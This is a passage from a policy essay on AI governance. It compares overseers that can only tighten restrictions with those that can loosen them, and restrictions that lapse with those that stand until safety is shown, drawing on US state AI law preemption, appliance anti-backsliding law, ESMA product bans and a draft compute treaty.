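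In the model, a federal choice that Congress never revises corresponds to the fixed rule, which has an expected loss of 0.083. States left to themselves would do better as long as their errors stayed below about 0.29, even if every error were on the strict side. But this comparison favors the states, because it assumes they know how much strictness each case warrants and that Congress learns nothing.

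The dispute over state AI laws has followed this pattern since 2025. Republicans in Congress first proposed blocking state regulation of AI for ten years, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the plan from a budget bill. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* reports that House Republicans later failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. In December the president ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding.

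An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a state may yield to pressure and weaken its law before a court rules. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one based on notices while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were pending. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new law drops many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

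In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined federal transparency and audit rules with a three-year override of state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, thought it was the best federal safety framework for advanced AI proposed so far, but concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the override made it harmful on balance. A letter from 203 state lawmakers also opposed the override, and Fiefia said that three years is a very long time in AI.

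In July, the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the bill targets. States would keep their laws on how people and businesses use AI, on protecting minors and on their own purchases.

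The July version also shows how a ceiling can leave a gap. It would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds that determine which developers the law covers, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about a third of that in a year, and a developer that reached it then could fall outside the law. Congress would have to amend the Act to cover that developer, and the override might prevent a state from acting sooner.

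On 19 November Trahan published a new outline that makes the federal law a floor instead of a ceiling, so more protective state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the end of the month. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Trahan may proceed without him.

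Some defenders of state authority don't want states to be a backstop for the most powerful models. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association took a similar position on 22 November. It said the federal government should oversee national and international risks, and states should govern AI's uses in areas they already regulate. Under that division, state and local governments could not add to federal rules where the dangers are greatest.

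### The cost of many overseers

The technology industry argues for a single rulebook partly on grounds of cost. Its trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that overriding such laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that most of this is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the group assumes would follow. The figure is therefore weak evidence on whether state rules are too strict.

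A better argument for the industry follows from the formula. A developer that cannot adapt its model to each state has to satisfy the strictest of up to fifty. Suppose each state's judgment of *s* has an independent error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. One such state acting alone would produce an expected loss of about 0.003. The strictest of fifty would be too strict by almost 0.1 on average, and the expected loss would be about 0.009. This happens even if no state is biased, because the state that errs furthest towards strictness sets the rule for the whole country. The loss is still much smaller than the 0.04 from a lax authority with no overseer, but that advantage would disappear if the states' errors ranged up to about 0.21 in either direction.

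State rules can also conflict outright. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group, cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Following the stricter rule doesn't solve the problem when a company cannot obey both. Even opponents of broad pre-emption accept that some cases justify it. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Scholar Authors Discuss Their Books on Preemption Part Two* mentions conflicting physical requirements, and differences between rules that make production hugely more expensive, but describes such cases as rare. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts one at a time.

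A floor also requires someone to decide which law is more protective. Suppose federal law required an audit every year and incident reports within three days, while a state required an audit every six months but allowed fifteen days for reports. The state law would be stricter on audits and laxer on reporting. A court could enforce the stricter rule on each subject, or compare the laws as a whole and enforce only one. Trahan had not released the bill's full text by late November, so companies and states could not tell which method a court would have to use.

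## The case for giving one body both powers

The case for an overseer that can only tighten restrictions depends on regulators nearly always being too lax. People who want one body to hold both powers expect overly strict rules to be more common than that, partly because a rule that was right when a regulator set it can become too strict much later.

### Weighing both errors

Suppose a regulator thinks a new model is dangerous with probability *p*. Releasing a dangerous model would do harm *H*, and blocking a safe one would lose a benefit *B*. A regulator that answers for both errors should block the model when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which means when

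*p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*).

If a dangerous model would do nine times as much harm as a safe one would do good, a regulator that gives full weight to both should block any model that is more than 10% likely to be dangerous. A regulator that is accountable only for harm has no reason to release a model that carries any risk. One that counts lost benefits at a tenth of their value will block any model that is more than about 1% likely to be dangerous.

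This argument is about a body's duties as much as its powers. A legislature could require an overseer to weigh lost benefits before tightening a rule without letting it loosen one. But that overseer could not reverse a decision to tighten that was wrong despite proper weighing, or that later events had made wrong.

### Rules that go out of date

Suppose a rule starts at 0.5 on the earlier scale of strictness from 0 to 1, exactly what the risk warrants. Each year the warranted level rises or falls by 0.1, with equal probability. A well-informed body with both powers would keep the rule at the warranted level, but a body that could never loosen a rule, even one it had set itself, would keep it at the highest level the risk had ever warranted.

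After four years, that body's rule would be too strict by about 0.12 on average. Its expected loss, again the square of the error, would be 0.028, compared with 0.04 if nobody had changed the rule. The power to tighten therefore removes less than a third of the loss, and adding the power to loosen would remove the rest.

The result is very different if the warranted level mostly rises. If it has a 90% chance of rising each year, the body that can only tighten has an expected loss of 0.0015 after four years, compared with 0.117 for a rule that is never changed. The case for a power to loosen therefore depends heavily on whether the risk moves in both directions. AI risk plausibly does, since new capabilities can warrant stricter rules and better safeguards can warrant looser ones.

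### Working around a restriction

When nobody can relax a restriction directly, people who think it too strict look for another way to loosen it, which may be slower or do more damage. The European Commission, for example, could not postpone duties under the EU AI Act without a new law, and legislators then used that law to loosen other parts of the Act. They might have done so anyway, but they would have had less opportunity if the Commission had held a limited power to move the dates.

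### What critics of the American approach want

The US government's restriction of two Anthropic models in June 2026 drew criticism from people who wanted clearer limits on such decisions. *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026), published the day after the directive, judged it against four principles: companies should know the rules that apply to them, they should know them early enough to comply, officials should act only where they have clear authority, and officials should treat like cases alike. On the last point, Frazier argued that if the models' hacking abilities justified the restriction, other developers with similar models should be getting letters too.

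Frazier wants Congress to pass a framework for AI governance, though he does not draft one. He quotes Anthropic, which accepted that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" but wanted a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made more specific demands after the models returned. It wants the government to publish its reasons for a restriction and let companies and scientists criticise and appeal against it. It also wants Congress to define officials' powers and limit them to significant risks. The institute dislikes approval systems like the one for new medicines, but considers the current arrangement worse in some respects because nobody knows what would make a model safe enough to release. Anthropic had to negotiate privately with the White House to get the restriction lifted.

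These critics want the company to have a way to invoke the government's power to relax restrictions, and to know the test for using it. The government already had that power and used it, and none of them asks for a new one. Their complaint also weakens a simple version of the case for giving one body both powers, because an authority that can lift restrictions at its discretion can reward companies it likes and keep others waiting. The Cato Institute warns of this kind of favouritism.

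### A law that forbids loosening

American appliance law has barred a regulator from loosening its own rules since 1987, long enough to see the effects. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act lets the Department of Energy set minimum efficiency standards for products such as refrigerators and washing machines. Under the Act's "anti-backsliding" clause, 42 U.S.C. 6295(o)(1), the Secretary of Energy "may not prescribe any amended standard" that increases the energy a product may use or lowers the efficiency it must reach. The clause also bars the Secretary from raising the limits on water use for showerheads, taps, toilets and urinals.

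This non-regression clause is stricter than those in the EU AI Act because it applies to each product rather than to the overall level of protection. The department cannot make up for a weaker dishwasher standard with a tougher one for ovens. Lieberman (2025), of the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, complained to Congress that the department may keep or tighten a standard but never loosen it.

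The law does make the department weigh both errors before it tightens. A new standard must be technologically feasible and economically justified, given its effects on manufacturers and consumers. *Testimony of Andrew deLaski* (deLaski, 2025) reports that the Biden administration left a third of the 36 standards it reviewed unchanged. DeLaski heads the Appliance Standards Awareness Project, which campaigns for the standards, but the figure suggests that a regulator without the power to loosen standards won't necessarily tighten them at every opportunity.

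### When the clause starts to bind

On 22 January 2001, two days after George W. Bush became president, the department published a Clinton administration rule on central air conditioners. The rule raised the minimum efficiency rating for the most common type from 10 to 13. The rating compares the cooling a unit delivers over a season with the electricity it uses. Manufacturers had until January 2006 to comply.

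The new administration delayed the rule's formal effective date in February and suspended it indefinitely in April. A trade association asked for a rating of 12, and in May 2002 the department withdrew the standard of 13 and adopted 12. It argued that the clause protected a standard only from its effective date, which had never arrived.

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), the Second Circuit ruled against the department, holding that the clause binds from the day the department publishes a standard in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Congress had set deadlines for publication. Under the department's reading, the department could meet a deadline by publishing a standard and then suspend it forever. Manufacturers would also never know which standard to prepare for.

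The department objected that a company facing an excessive standard could then turn only to the courts. The judges replied that Congress had intended this. Anyone harmed by a standard has 60 days to petition an appeals court. That remedy can help against a standard that was wrong from the start, but it is little use against one that becomes too strict ten years later.

The ruling restored the rating of 13, which *13 SEER Standard for Central Air Conditioners and Heat Pumps* describes as a 30% increase in efficiency over what the law then required. This is the clearest effect attributable to the clause, because without the clause the department could have kept its rating of 12 if it had followed the proper procedure.

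### Ways round the clause

Later administrations tried changing what a standard applied to. In 2020 the department created separate classes for dishwashers and laundry machines with short cycles, which left those machines without the existing efficiency limits. The Biden administration abolished the classes in 2022, but in 2024 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, found that decision arbitrary. The court also thought that Congress had never let the department regulate the water use of such machines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025).

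In May 2025 the department proposed to weaken or eliminate 17 standards, arguing that the clause protects only the levels that Congress wrote into the law. Under this reading, the department could undo any tightening of its own and return to the levels Congress set. It also proposed removing some products, such as air cleaners, from the programme.

The law professor Dan Farber pointed out in *No, DOE, You Can't Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (Legal Planet, 2025) that the clause covers every product in the programme, including those the department added itself, for which Congress never set a figure. On the department's reading, the clause would protect nothing in those cases. The Congressional Research Service also thought the 2004 ruling seemed to conflict with parts of the department's argument. In November 2026, Lev, Hodges and Neal's *DOE Energy Efficiency Rollbacks Portend Clashes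 With States* still described the department as considering the cutbacks.

Because publication triggers the clause, a new administration also has a reason to stop a rule just before it is published. According to Utility Dive, officials had signed a new standard for electric motors and released it to the public, but the department never published it in the Federal Register. The department can also give relief by delaying enforcement. The Western Journal's *Biden's DOE Set Invasive Rules Over Your Stove, Furnace, and Washer* reports that the department will not seek penalties under a standard for commercial water heaters until October 2027, a year after the standard takes effect. The department cited a pending court case, so the clause may not be the reason for the delay.

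Congress and the courts can still remove standards. In May 2025 the president signed resolutions repealing three recent ones, including one for tankless gas water heaters. The law that allows these resolutions also bars an agency from reissuing substantially the same rule unless Congress authorises it, so a repeal by this route also limits the agency's power to tighten. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled for several states that had challenged the 2024 standards for stoves and cooktops.

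The Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026) also announced a proposal to change how the department sets future standards, which the clause does not require it to adopt. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump administration moves to gut energy efficiency rules for home appliances*, this would rule out further updates in many cases. The change may not be permanent, since the Biden administration reversed similar changes made in 2020.

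Supporters of symmetric authority are therefore right that a ban on loosening leads to workarounds. The bans on direct weakening explain the new classes and the strained reading of the clause fairly well. But most of the pressure for these workarounds came from changes of president, and a simpler power to loosen would have let each administration act on it sooner. Whether that would have been better depends on whether the standards were too strict, which the two sides dispute. The department estimated that its 2025 package would save $11 billion, while deLaski's group calculated that the rollbacks would add $43 billion to utility bills.

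### Missed deadlines

The department has often been late in setting new standards. *Energy Efficiency* (2007), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the department had missed all 34 deadlines that had come due. It had issued 11 of the rules late and had not issued the other 23, some of which were up to 15 years overdue. A national laboratory estimated that delays for just four groups of products would cost the country at least $28 billion in lost savings by 2030.

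The department was missing deadlines before the clause existed, so the clause can't be the only cause of delay, though it does give companies more reason to fight a standard that the department can never lower. By 1983 the department had missed several deadlines, and it then decided that nine kinds of appliance needed no standards. A court rejected its reasoning in 1985, when the law was ten years old and no standards were yet in place.

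The department attributed later delays to an overambitious timetable, analyses that it had to do one after another, and slow internal reviews. Experts consulted by GAO also blamed lengthy legal review, a lack of resources and the work's low priority within the department. In the mid-1990s, the department withdrew a proposal covering eight products because of strong industry opposition, and Congress then imposed a one-year moratorium. The clause may have stiffened that opposition. GAO could not establish the root causes because the department had not kept the data needed to locate the bottlenecks.

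The problem continued after 2007, when Congress introduced regular reviews of every standard. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project counted missed deadlines for 28 products as of March 2021. A ban on loosening standards does not make a regulator tighten them, and even a regulator with a legal duty to consider tightening has often failed to decide on time.

### Giving the department both powers

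H.R. 4626, which the House passed in February 2026, would let the department revoke standards. The vote was 217 to 190, with seven Democrats in favour, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of February 24, 2026* (2026). Under the text in the Congressional Record (2026), anyone could petition for a revocation, and the department would have 180 days to decide after accepting the petition. It would have three years for a petition for a new or amended standard, so relaxing a rule could be much quicker than tightening one.

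The department would also have to evaluate each new standard within two years. If it found the standard unfeasible or economically unjustified, the standard would no longer apply. Manufacturers would normally have five years to comply, so the evaluation would come before they had to meet the standard. The department could use new forecasts, but it would have little evidence of how the standard worked in practice.

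Even after a federal standard was revoked, it would stop states from setting their own. This goes well beyond giving one body both powers, since it would also prevent other bodies from correcting the department if it loosened restrictions too much.

Under Senator Mike Lee's Energy Efficiency Reform Act, introduced in August 2026, the department would hold both powers but need stronger proof to relax a standard than to tighten one. It could weaken a standard only with "clear and convincing evidence" that the change was necessary for one of several reasons, such as keeping out foreign competitors. The bill would also cancel two existing standards, and by late summer it had no cosponsors.

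### Pressure and investment

Defenders of the clause reply that companies would lobby a regulator with both powers for weaker rules. Farber argues that when companies can't get a standard weakened, they have more reason to find cheaper ways of meeting it. The air-conditioner case supports him, because the department lowered the standard from 13 to 12 after a trade association asked it to.

The 2025 proposals show that politicians can also push for rollbacks when the companies themselves object. The Western Journal reports that manufacturers of the affected products and their trade associations filed more than 30 comments against the rollbacks and none in support. Many had already invested in more efficient products and feared competition from cheap imports. Trade associations also worried that states would fill the gap with differing rules, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

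A power to loosen can discourage companies from investing early to meet a standard, even if the regulator never uses it. Suppose a company would gain $20 million by preparing early, but would lose $30 million if the regulator later withdrew the standard. The investment is worthwhile only if the chance of withdrawal is below 40%. DeLaski objects on these grounds to the two-year evaluation in H.R. 4626, arguing that it would leave manufacturers unsure of a standard while they were redesigning products to meet it.

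The lock protects investors from reversals by the department, but not by Congress or the courts. It also protects them whether or not the standard is good. A company that has paid to meet an excessive standard may want to keep that standard because it burdens competitors.

### What carries over to AI

The dispute over which standards the clause protects could easily recur under the EU AI Act if the European Commission wanted to remove a use it had itself added to the high-risk list. The American department's 2025 argument implies that only the legislature's original level counts, while the Second Circuit's reasoning suggests that later additions count too. A legislature that wants to stop regulators from relaxing AI rules can avoid years of litigation by specifying the baseline and when a new rule becomes part of it.

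Definitions also need protection in both fields. An official who cannot weaken the duties on high-risk AI could get much the same result by changing what counts as high-risk. The EU AI Act's non-regression test partly prevents this, because it also covers the conditions for that classification.

The argument from investment applies better to lasting requirements, such as safety testing, than to stop orders. A developer that has built a testing laboratory may not want a regulator to excuse its rivals from testing. When a regulator stops a model, however, the developer's investment is usually in the model itself, and keeping the order in place does not protect that investment.

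The right level of strictness also changes differently for appliances and AI. A given appliance standard tends to become easier to meet as technology improves. DeLaski reports that the most efficient top-loading washing machines now on sale are 35% more efficient than the best the department identified in 2012. A regulator that can only tighten therefore has a fairly good chance of staying close to the right level, much as in the model where warranted strictness mostly rises. Advances in AI capabilities may also warrant stricter rules, but a repaired fault or a new safeguard can remove the reason for a particular restriction within weeks.

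When a restriction takes effect immediately, courts are a weaker substitute for a power to loosen it. Air-conditioner manufacturers had five years between publication and compliance, long enough for a court to rule before they had to change what they sold. Anthropic had 90 minutes to act on the June 2026 directive, so its models would have been offline during even a quick court case.

It is also much easier to tell whether an appliance standard has become weaker than whether an AI restriction has. An approved test determines each machine's rating, and a minimum rating of 12 is weaker than one of 13. An AI regulator might replace a ban on one capability with continuous monitoring and restrictions on who can use it. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether that lowers protection, and under a clause that forbids loosening, they would have to settle the disagreement before they could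 adopt the new safeguards.

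## The case for deciding in advance when a restriction ends

Who may relax a restriction matters less if the restriction itself specifies how it will end. Some proposals make a restriction lapse on a set date unless somebody renews it. Others keep it in force until somebody shows that lifting it is safe. The two approaches would give the same result if officials always made well-informed decisions on time. When officials are too busy, divided or unsure to act, the first approach ends the restriction and the second keeps it in force.

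### Restrictions that lapse unless somebody renews them

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes time-limited orders for AI, in response to the June 2026 directive on two Anthropic models. The US government would have to produce a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before making a company suspend public access to a model. The commerce and intelligence committees in both houses of Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours of the order. The order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

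The think tank borrowed the written findings and the notice to Congress from American laws on sanctions and foreign investment. It argues that a company could appeal a written finding instead of negotiating in private, and that an expiry date would stop the government from using an open-ended order as leverage. The June restriction lasted nineteen days, so a 30-day limit would not have shortened it. The limit might still have strengthened Anthropic's position, because the government would have had to justify the restriction again by 12 July.

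The requirement of ongoing harm could have made more difference than the time limit. In June, officials worried that people could bypass one model's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks, but they disclosed no specific threat. On a strict reading of the requirement, they could not have issued the order until someone had done damage with the model. The same would be true of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

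It is also unclear what would count as new evidence. Suppose a developer leaves a fault unfixed for a month. The original evidence still holds, but it isn't new. Renewal is easy if the government can satisfy the requirement by repeating its test and getting the same result. Otherwise, the developer can wait for the order to expire without fixing the fault.

The proposal would at least separate the body that assesses a model from the one that restricts it. The government's testing centre, CAISI, would review models, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau could enforce a restriction only if CAISI had supported it with a written finding. The Atlantic Council concedes that CAISI is short of money and lacks a confirmed director. It also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can trigger a restriction, so it wants thresholds for review that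 do not depend on what companies volunteer.

An older American law, Section 303 of the Clean Air Act, goes further and gives a court the decision on renewal. It grew out of an emergency power that Congress created in 1970 and broadened in 1977, according to George Washington University's *Legislative History and a Recounting of § 303 Uses*. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency can use it on evidence that a source of pollution presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health, welfare or the environment (Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 7603*). The agency can therefore act before anyone has fallen ill, but it must first consult state and local authorities and try to confirm its information (OpenJurist's *42 USC 7603*).

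Under the U.S. Code (2011), an emergency order takes effect immediately and lasts for up to 60 days. If the agency files a lawsuit within that time, the order continues for another 14 days, or longer if the court allows. The agency can therefore keep a factory shut for at most 74 days without a judge's agreement.

The best evidence here on how expiry dates work in practice comes from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU financial regulator that has renewed its own time-limited orders. ESMA can ban or restrict a financial product across the EU if the product seriously threatens investors or markets and neither existing EU law nor national regulators have dealt with the threat adequately. It first used this power in 2018. According to ESMA's *Product Intervention*, each measure could last no more than three months, though ESMA could renew it. National regulators can make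 their own measures permanent.

### Restrictions that stand until safety is shown

People who prefer the opposite default usually have larger or less reversible dangers in mind. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, from the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, calls for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It says the ban should not end before there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it.

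The second condition makes sense given the reasons for the ban. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* lists economic displacement and lost civil liberties alongside possible human extinction. Scientists could agree on how to control a superintelligence without settling whether the public wants one that takes most people's jobs.

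Neither condition comes with a way to measure it or someone to decide whether it has been met. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi reports that the organisers' polling found 64% agreement with their position and 5% support for the status quo. This indicates support for a ban, but it does not establish how much support for ending one would count as strong. Both conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, so a government could keep the ban even after they were met.

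Scher and colleagues offer more detailed conditions alongside their draft treaty but leave the exact terms open. Before lifting the restrictions, governments might require that researchers have a record, built over several years, of solving problems in alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They might also require an established consensus that methods for aligning a superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

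Scher and colleagues think the halt could last for decades. In their view, a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. Governments can end a long halt early if alignment proves easy, but extending a short one is no use once somebody has built a superintelligence that escapes control.

This burden of proof is hard to meet because the ban also limits the evidence. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, though the technical body may grant exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations and medical technology. Researchers would therefore have to gather their evidence mostly from smaller models. But Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced capability levels, where humanity could not recover from a failure. If they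 are right, years of success with small models will be weak evidence about large ones. The cautious global project might eventually supply better evidence, but governments would have to decide to start it before they had that evidence.

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) avoids much of this difficulty by letting officials build and test AI systems they are not yet allowed to use. O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, writes about the US government's own AI. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse to take part in abuses, but the government could build AI systems that always obey. An AI system that searched government and commercial data for possible crimes could also let a president investigate political opponents while ignoring allies.

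Congress would ban the use of AI in areas such as criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployment. To use a system in one of these areas, the president would submit a description of it, its safeguards, permitted users and test results. Congress could then approve that system by ordinary law, and the ban would still cover all others. The original statute would exempt testing and development, along with narrow AI systems that are unlikely to displace many officials.

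An approval can also have an expiry date. O'Keefe suggests that Congress could make approvals lapse in particularly risky cases, or cancel them if the government breaks their conditions. The ban applies again when an approval lapses, whereas under the Atlantic Council's proposal it is the restriction that lapses, which allows the AI model to return.

O'Keefe accepts that gridlock is a reasonable objection, since a Congress that can't agree would leave useful systems banned, however good their test results. He proposes a new technical office for Congress, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties, so that both sides have advice they trust. That would help members who are unsure about a system, but it would do much less to sway members who understand the system and want to deny the president a success.

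### When the members of the treaty disagree

The draft treaty combines the two defaults. Under Article III, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, can make an emergency change to the training caps, but the change lapses after 30 days unless every member of the Executive Council (initially the United States and China) approves it.

Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ operations, and on 1 March the Director-General cuts it to 10²³ because somebody has found a more efficient way to train dangerous models. The United States wants to keep the lower cap, but China objects. On 31 March the cap returns to 10²⁴. The member that objects to the tighter limit gets the old one back, but has to accept the tighter one for 30 days first.

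Suppose instead that the Director-General proposes raising the cap to 10²⁵ because alignment research has gone well. China agrees, but the United States objects. The objection takes effect immediately, and the cap stays at 10²⁴. The emergency power would not normally help supporters of the higher cap, because it would apply only if keeping the old cap posed a security risk.

A single council member can therefore block a permanent change to the original cap in either direction. Under Article III's emergency procedure, it is unclear whether a member could use their general veto over the technical body's decisions during the first 30 days. It is also unclear whether the Director-General could impose the same cut again on the thirty-first day. If so, a temporary cut could last indefinitely without the council's approval.

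Risk can rise while the council is deadlocked over the cap, because training methods keep improving. If they become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve after two years what once took 9 × 10²⁴. That is more than twice the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. To hold capability steady, the council would have to cut the cap to about 1.1 × 10²³ operations over those two years. A member that wanted looser limits could block every cut and wait. The treaty tries to prevent this by restricting research into better training methods, so how strict the cap is in practice depends on how well the research restriction works.

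### Rules that can only loosen

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider building such rules into AI chips. Each chip would contain a secure processor that enforces an agreed set of rules. In their basic design, a group of major states would have to sign every change, and each set of rules would expire after a period such as three months. A chip that had not received a newer set by then would lock itself.

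Under this scheme, the permission to compute expires, so one state could threaten to disable everyone's chips by refusing to sign. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the existing rules when the states can't agree on new ones. But some states could then cheat by agreeing to stricter rules and secretly extending the old ones for use in their own data centres.

They also discuss a "ratchet", under which the rules can only become more permissive. This is the reverse of an overseer that can only tighten them. A simple way to build such a ratchet is to make updates optional, since owners will install only those that give them more freedom.

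If updates can only loosen a chip's rules, its owner needn't fear that a later update will impose abusive ones, such as a requirement to report back to some authority. Aarne and Petrie think such a ratchet could suit the aftermath of a major AI incident, when governments agree that the danger is real but do not know how far it extends. The first rules might ban all computing above a moderate size. Governments could then add exceptions for particular kinds of work as they learned which were safe.

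Aarne and Petrie don't recommend the device for most situations, because governments often need to start with permissive rules and tighten them as evidence arrives. With optional updates, governments could not force owners to repair a security flaw. More efficient training methods could make computing below the original limit dangerous, and nobody could lower the limit on chips already in use.

In the earlier model, the risk is as likely to rise as to fall. A body that can only loosen rules, and always loosens them as far as the current risk warrants, then ends up too lax by as much as a body that can only tighten them ends up too strict. The body that can only loosen could do better by loosening less than the evidence seems to justify, because it cannot take back an exception. This kind of ratchet therefore works best when the first rules are very strict and later exceptions are cautious,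 which is roughly the situation Aarne and Petrie describe.

### Choosing the default

The choice between lapsing and standing matters only when officials fail to make a proper decision. Suppose they decide correctly 80% of the time, and in the remaining 20% the default applies. Let *p* be the probability that a restricted model is still dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model costs 9 units, and keeping a safe one off the market costs 1. The expected losses are

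lapse: 0.2 × 9*p*  stand: 0.2 × (1 − *p*).

| Probability that the model is still dangerous | Loss if the restriction lapses by default | Loss if it stands by default |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The two defaults are equally good at 10%, which is also the threshold at which a regulator that weighs both errors would block the model in the first place. If the harm were 999 times the lost benefit, the threshold would fall to 0.1%.

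Both camps can therefore be right about the cases they have in mind. A developer may well repair a fault within a month, and the remaining danger may be modest, which favours an order that lapses. A superintelligence that nobody knows how to control would still be dangerous after 30 days, and the harm would be enormous. The difficult cases lie in between, such as a model with a serious cyber capability that its developer says it has contained.

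In the model, officials miss decisions unintentionally, but they can also use a default deliberately. An official who wants to keep a restriction can renew it without looking at the evidence, and one who wants to end it quietly can let the date pass without signing anything. An expiry date may also make inaction bias work against the restriction, since doing nothing now ends it. But signing a renewal takes little effort, and an official who expects blame for any later accident will probably sign.

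### What happened to ESMA's bans

ESMA banned the sale of binary options to ordinary investors from 2 July 2018. Binary options are bets that pay one of two fixed amounts depending on, for example, a share price. From 1 August it also restricted contracts for differences, which let people bet on price movements with borrowed money. ESMA renewed each measure three times and then let both expire in July 2019 (ESMA, 2020).

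The reviews led to changes, at least at first. After its first review of the ban, ESMA exempted binary options that ran for at least 90 days, came with a prospectus and were fully hedged by the provider. It also exempted products that could not pay back less than the investor had put in. After its first review of the other measure, it fixed a problem with the compulsory risk warning, which was too long for some advertising platforms. ESMA surveyed national regulators for its reviews and found that investors' average costs had fallen while the share of profitable accounts had stayed about the same.

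ESMA could have changed the measures between reviews, so it didn't legally need the expiry dates to make these corrections, but the dates did force it to gather evidence within three months. Both changes ESMA describes came at the first review, which fits the idea that later renewals tend to become routine but does not prove it.

In most countries, the products did not return to the market when ESMA's measures expired. Nearly all national regulators replaced the measures with ones that have no expiry date, and ESMA had urged them to make these at least as strict. Slovenia's ban on binary options was still only a proposal when ESMA issued its opinion on it on 23 August 2019, more than seven weeks after the EU-wide ban had lapsed. Unless another Slovenian rule covered these products, firms could sell them there in the meantime. A regulator must still revoke its national measure if the legal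 conditions for it no longer hold.

ESMA itself came to dislike the short limit. It complained that each renewal took a lot of staff time, partly because it had to collect data from across the EU and translate every measure into all the official languages. It also thought the danger from such a product was unlikely to disappear even within six months. ESMA asked the European Commission for a way to make its measures permanent or, failing that, for a limit of 18 months.

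By then, legislators had agreed to lengthen the interval. The current law, as published by EUR-Lex (2025), requires ESMA to review a measure at least every six months and allows it to renew the measure annually after two renewals. The law still refers to renewals, but it no longer contains the sentence under which a measure expired if ESMA did not renew it.

Two measures by one regulator are weak evidence, but they suggest that an early deadline can improve a restriction and that a regulator convinced of a danger will look for a more lasting way to control it. ESMA's case for longer intervals depends on binary options staying much the same from year to year. An AI developer can replace a model's safeguards within weeks, so a review after 30 days is more likely to find that something has changed.

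A regulator that cannot keep to a timetable is a more serious problem for expiry dates. If an AI regulator were as slow as the US Department of Energy has been with appliance standards, its orders would lapse because it had not finished the paperwork, whether or not the models were safe. Requiring a court's agreement, as the Clean Air Act does, makes routine renewal harder, but it also gives a slow agency more to prepare before the deadline.

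## Whether one-directional authority leads to too much restriction or too little

An overseer that can never lift its own restrictions is likely to restrict too little at first and too much later. It has a reason to hold back at first because any restriction it imposes may last indefinitely, and once imposed, the restriction stays in force even if the danger passes. The calculations below on accumulation and waiting apply only to an overseer that cannot undo its own restrictions, not to one that merely cannot loosen other bodies' rules.

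### How restrictions accumulate

In the earlier example of an outdated rule, a body kept its rule at the highest level the risk had ever warranted. We can see where the average excess comes from by assuming that the warranted level starts at zero and moves one step up or down each period, with equal probability.

Over four periods there are 16 equally likely paths. In six of them the warranted level never rises above its starting point. It peaks at one step in four paths, at two steps in another four, at three steps in one and at four steps in one. The expected level of the rule is therefore

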